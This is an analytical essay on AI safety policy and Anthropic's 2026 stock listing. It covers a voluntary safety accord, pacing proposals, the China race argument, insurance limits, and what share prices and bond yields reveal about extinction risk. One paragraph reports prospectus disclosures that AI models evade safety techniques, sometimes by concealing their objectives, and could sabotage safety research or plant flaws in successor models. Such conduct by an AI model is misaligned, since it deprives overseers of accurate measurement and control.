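The government first responded on 29 September, when Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny. Amodei later wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

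The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so the government cannot punish a company for ignoring it. It does not limit the companies' speed or require them to publish what their auditors find. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's model, such an accord makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely but leaves the companies racing.

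The accord may still be a useful beginning. A company that has already set up a process for outside audits will find it cheaper to comply with a law that requires them. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. The risk is that legislators treat the accord as a substitute for such a law.

### The appeal to China

Amodei wants companies to slow down but not to stop. In his November essay, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic makes the same case at greater length in a paper about the United States and China in 2028, arguing that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their task is largely to avoid squandering it.

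This is Altman's 2015 argument with China in place of Google. It is stronger in one respect, because no American court or legislature can make a Chinese lab stop. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, thought the September debate was as much about competition with China and deadlock in Washington as about safety.

The argument allows for some delay, and Amodei's own figures indicate how much. ABC News reports his view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose the lead is *L* months, American companies slow to a fraction *s* of full speed, and Chinese companies continue at a fraction *c* of that same full speed. China catches up after *L*/(*c* − *s*) months. The extra time that American researchers gain before then, compared with going at full speed, is

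*L*(1 − *s*)/(*c* − *s*).

If China continues at full speed (*c* = 1), this comes to *L* however much the American companies slow down, so a nine-month lead gives nine extra months. But in September Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". To get that without losing the lead, he needs China to slow down as well. If export controls on chips held Chinese companies to three quarters of full speed and American companies went at half speed, the same lead would give 18 extra months. This is why he combines pacing with export controls. Those controls could make China less willing to cooperate, however, and his third step requires its cooperation.

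Whether China's arrival would justify hurrying also depends on what would happen next. If nobody can control a superintelligent system, its nationality hardly matters, because everyone dies either way. The appeal to China has force only in the cases where the Chinese system stays under human control. Suppose that hurrying lowers the chance of China being first by 20 percentage points, that a Chinese system would stay under control 80% of the time, and that Chinese dominance would be half as bad as extinction. If both countries were equally careful, hurrying would be worth at most

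20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 points

of added extinction risk. Someone who thought Chinese dominance a tenth as bad as extinction would accept 1.6 points. People who use the argument seldom say which of these numbers they have in mind.

Amodei's reasons for fearing China are serious. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay that criticises his position, cites his worries about swarms of autonomous armed drones and a "global totalitarian dictatorship" with complete surveillance, and quotes his description of China as already autocratic. But such powers would be dangerous in anyone's hands. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As Nolan recounts, President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of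 War declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic is fighting that decision in court, and a district court largely agreed with it. The American and Chinese governments are not equivalent, since an American company can sue, but the dispute weakens the assumption that AI will be used well if a democracy gets it first.

Chinese leaders can reason about the United States in the same way, and extinction would kill them too. The two governments have begun to talk, and Amodei welcomed a White House agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit the speed of development, but if each side believes the other fears the same disaster, it can be less certain that its rival will go ahead, and the case for going first becomes less certain too.

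### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus six weeks after asking the industry to slow down. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public. Anthropic warned of existential risk and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern.

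A long list of risks in a prospectus is weak evidence of candour, because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, gives nearly the opposite impression from the headlines. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, and tried to sound like a normal company.

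The passages about AI research are more informative because they describe how the company already works. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore sabotage the work meant to detect misalignment, or plant flaws in later models. The company also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, in some cases by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

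By Mowshowitz's account, the core of the business plan is nevertheless to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not manage this. In September Amodei had doubted whether anyone should pursue full recursive self-improvement. The two positions are consistent if he wants a rule for everyone, since a company can believe that it must keep going as long as its rivals do and still ask for a rule that stops them all. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that, apart from embedded evaluators, Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. But investors who paid for the plan would lose part of what they had bought if Amodei's proposals became law.

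Anthropic has signed leases and other deals for computing power that commit it to spending $900 billion in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). In October, Mowshowitz estimated the total at roughly $800 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the next twelve months' commitments alone would use up all of it.

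### A loss too large to insure

Anthropic warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident because of the scale of the harm, but the risk is also hard to insure because many customers could suffer losses at once. An insurer covering 1,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a year, can expect about ten fires and set its premiums accordingly. If the houses could only burn together, the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and be ruined in the other. AI resembles the second case because thousands of businesses use the same few models, and a single flaw could affect them all on one day.

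A disaster far short of extinction would exceed the industry's capacity. The botnet that Amodei thought possible within a year would cost at least ten times the $20 billion that Trout took as the industry's limit.

The sale of shares may have made Anthropic a little more careful about a disaster of that size, though not about extinction, for which the amount of cash is irrelevant. Shavell's judgment-proof problem shrinks as a company's assets grow. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed and has since raised nearly $118 billion more, so for now it could pay for a $200 billion accident. However, it has promised several times that sum to its suppliers, who would have claims on the same money as the victims.

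### The sale

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million (Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion, breaking the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June.

The total rose to $93.5 billion when the banks handling the sale exercised their option to buy more shares. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Most of these companies supply chips or computing power, and will get some of their money back when Anthropic buys from them. Google is also a direct rival, but its stake is too small beside its own AI business to change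 its incentives much. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger stake would reduce the temptation to skimp on safety, because it lowers what they call enmity: a company that owns part of its competitor loses less if the competitor wins.

The shares began trading on 19 November and rose 17% that day (The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026)), closing at $97.17, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said AI would go very differently if people were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention.

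### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, admit embedded evaluators, and submit to audits and to tests by government agencies or organisations those agencies license. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own development entirely. A pacing rule would let the government block the training or release of a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

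This goes well beyond the accord. Anthropic also added two measures of its own. It put off pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November until at least January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

The 14-day waiting period is a small measure. If the new model would make research 30% faster, working with the old one for those two weeks loses the company about three days of progress. The wait gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successors, and it sets a precedent for a longer wait.

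The six-week delay is more significant because Anthropic put off training a model, whereas it had previously withheld finished models from the public while continuing work on the next one. It did so without a rival's promise to do the same and, Amodei says, without any particular incident prompting it. The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus. The company also chose a comfortable moment, since an independent tester had just ranked its newest model first. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and said he would extend the delay if safety work had not gone well enough by January.

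Altman and Brockman published their own essay later that day. Lotz reported that they proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, so that humanity keeps "control over its own future". People in the field disagree even about that aim. Axios had reported the week before that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, an idea that Amodei rejected.

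### What a share price can say about extinction

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's second essay. The week before, they had fallen as low as $73.85, below the offering price (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). The rise from that low added nearly $600 billion to the company's value. These price movements are not evidence about human survival, for reasons that apply to any share.

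No asset pays out after extinction, so fear of extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one ten-year asset to another. Suppose a share and a government bond will each pay $100 in ten years if people are still alive. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before then, an investor should pay about 10% less for each, and the two still cost the same. Selling the share to buy the bond, or to hold cash or gold, would not protect him from extinction.

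The risk does make some difference between early and late payments. At the same yearly risk, a payment due next year loses only about 1% of its value, so extinction should count against companies whose profits lie far in the future. Anthropic is one of them. But the same news that makes extinction more likely can also make those profits larger. Suppose a share would be worth $60 if AI disappointed, $200 if AGI succeeded and nothing if everyone died, and that investors put the chances at 70%, 25% and 5%. The share is worth

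0.70 × 60 + 0.25 × 200 = $92.

Then a breakthrough changes the chances to 50%, 35% and 15%. The share is now worth $30 + $70 = $100. Its price has gone up even though the risk of extinction has tripled. A bond that pays $100 unless everyone dies would have fallen from $95 to $85, so the AI company's share looks even better by comparison.

Professional investors who doubted Anthropic's price gave ordinary business reasons. Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald told Newsweek that the valuation was too high for him, given how little anyone knew about the size of the market and how well the company was protected from competitors.

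### Looking in the bond market

Interest rates are a better place to look, because they measure how much people will give up now to have more later. Let ρ be a saver's impatience, *g* the growth he expects in his consumption, γ the rate at which extra consumption loses its value (as in Jones's formula) and *x* the yearly chance of extinction. He will lend only if the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is at least about

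*r* = ρ + γ*g* + *x*.

If he expects to be richer later, he has less reason to save. The same is true if he may be dead. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives:

| What savers expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth and no risk of extinction | 3% |
| 2% growth and a 10% risk over ten years | 4.1% |
| 2% growth and a 25% risk over ten years | 5.8% |
| 10% growth from AI and no risk of extinction | 11% |

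In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates to test whether markets expect AGI, and they developed the test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. Expecting AGI should raise these rates whether people think it will make them rich or kill them, so low rates are evidence that markets expect neither. Using inflation-linked bonds from several countries, they found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. Because rates were low in early 2023, they concluded that markets did not expect AI to transform the world, for good or ill, within about 30 years.

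Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used a different test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), examining American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had convinced investors that AGI was closer, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, that means investors came to expect either slower growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes, such as extinction or enormous wealth. But an event study measures surprise, so yields could also fall after the release of a good AI model if investors had expected a better one. These releases also came before AI was doing much of the research at frontier companies.

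Neither test is sensitive enough to show whether investors share the fears of people like Hubinger, who puts the risk above 10% within a decade. A 10% risk would add about one percentage point to a ten-year rate, but only about a third of a point to a 30-year rate if all the danger fell in the first ten years. Central banks, government deficits and demand for capital can easily move rates by that much. Borrowing became more expensive in 2026, but Ortutay attributes this partly to fear of inflation and partly to the AI companies' own demand for cash. Inflation-linked bonds can remove the effect of inflation fears, but not the effect of the companies' demand for cash.

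Someone convinced that the world will end in ten years can profit by taking out a longer loan and spending the money now. But banks will lend him only so much, and a billionaire who can already buy whatever he wants gains little by spending sooner. If people who believe this don't borrow on a large scale, interest rates will reflect the views of everyone else, most of whom have probably never considered the matter. Low rates are fair evidence that investors as a whole were not acting on a belief in imminent AGI, but much weaker evidence about whether the danger is real, since bond traders know no more about alignment than the researchers do.

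### Do public shareholders make slowing harder?

On paper, Anthropic's new shareholders have almost no say, though critics of the sale could fear that the company now has to please investors who want growth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the arrangement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses a majority of the directors. On matters put to stockholders in general, a single share held by the seven founders' joint company carries 50.1% of the votes. The suppliers who bought privately got shares with no votes, apart from any the law requires. Buyers in the public offering own about 6% of the company.

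Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so a court would be unlikely to overrule its directors if they delayed a model for safety, even though anyone with $2 million of its shares can now sue.

The arrangement protects the founders' freedom to decide whether to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a competent governance body rather than one built for AI safety. A shareholder who wanted Anthropic to stop would have no more power than one who wanted it to hurry. The founders' own interests therefore matter a good deal. They plan to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, which implies that they own about 9% of the company. The pledge gives them far less reason to take risks for personal wealth, but a founder who cares about the causes he supports will still want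 a high share price so that the gift is large.

Employees may be a stronger source of pressure. Many became millionaires and can now begin to sell their shares, whose price they see every day. In 2023, a decision by OpenAI's board put a pending share sale at risk, among other things, and nearly all the staff turned against the board. Anthropic's staff worry more about safety than most, and many have pledged shares to charity, but a long pause that halved the share price would test them too.

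The contracts for computing power probably matter more than any shareholder. Anthropic has promised to pay $70 billion a year, or about $8 billion every six weeks. During a delay, it can use those computers to serve customers or study safety, so the money is not wasted. But it must keep paying whether or not a new model brings in new revenue, and the commitments, which total $900 billion, are based on Anthropic becoming much larger than it is today. It would have made such commitments as a private company too. Selling shares gave it enough cash to cover several years of payments at next year's rate, which makes a short pause easier to afford. But the payments will grow after that, and Anthropic may need to raise more money from investors to meet them.

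The first test went well for Amodei. He announced a delay in training eleven days after the listing, and Anthropic's shares had one of their best days. But the Nasdaq index also rose 1.45% that day, and the shares had already gained 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)), so the rise does not establish that investors reward caution. Some investors may have taken the essay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful, and others may have welcomed rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors. At most, the rise shows that investors tolerated a six-week delay by the company with the leading model. If Amodei extends the delay in January and a rival's model has overtaken his by then, shareholders will have a clearer reason to object.
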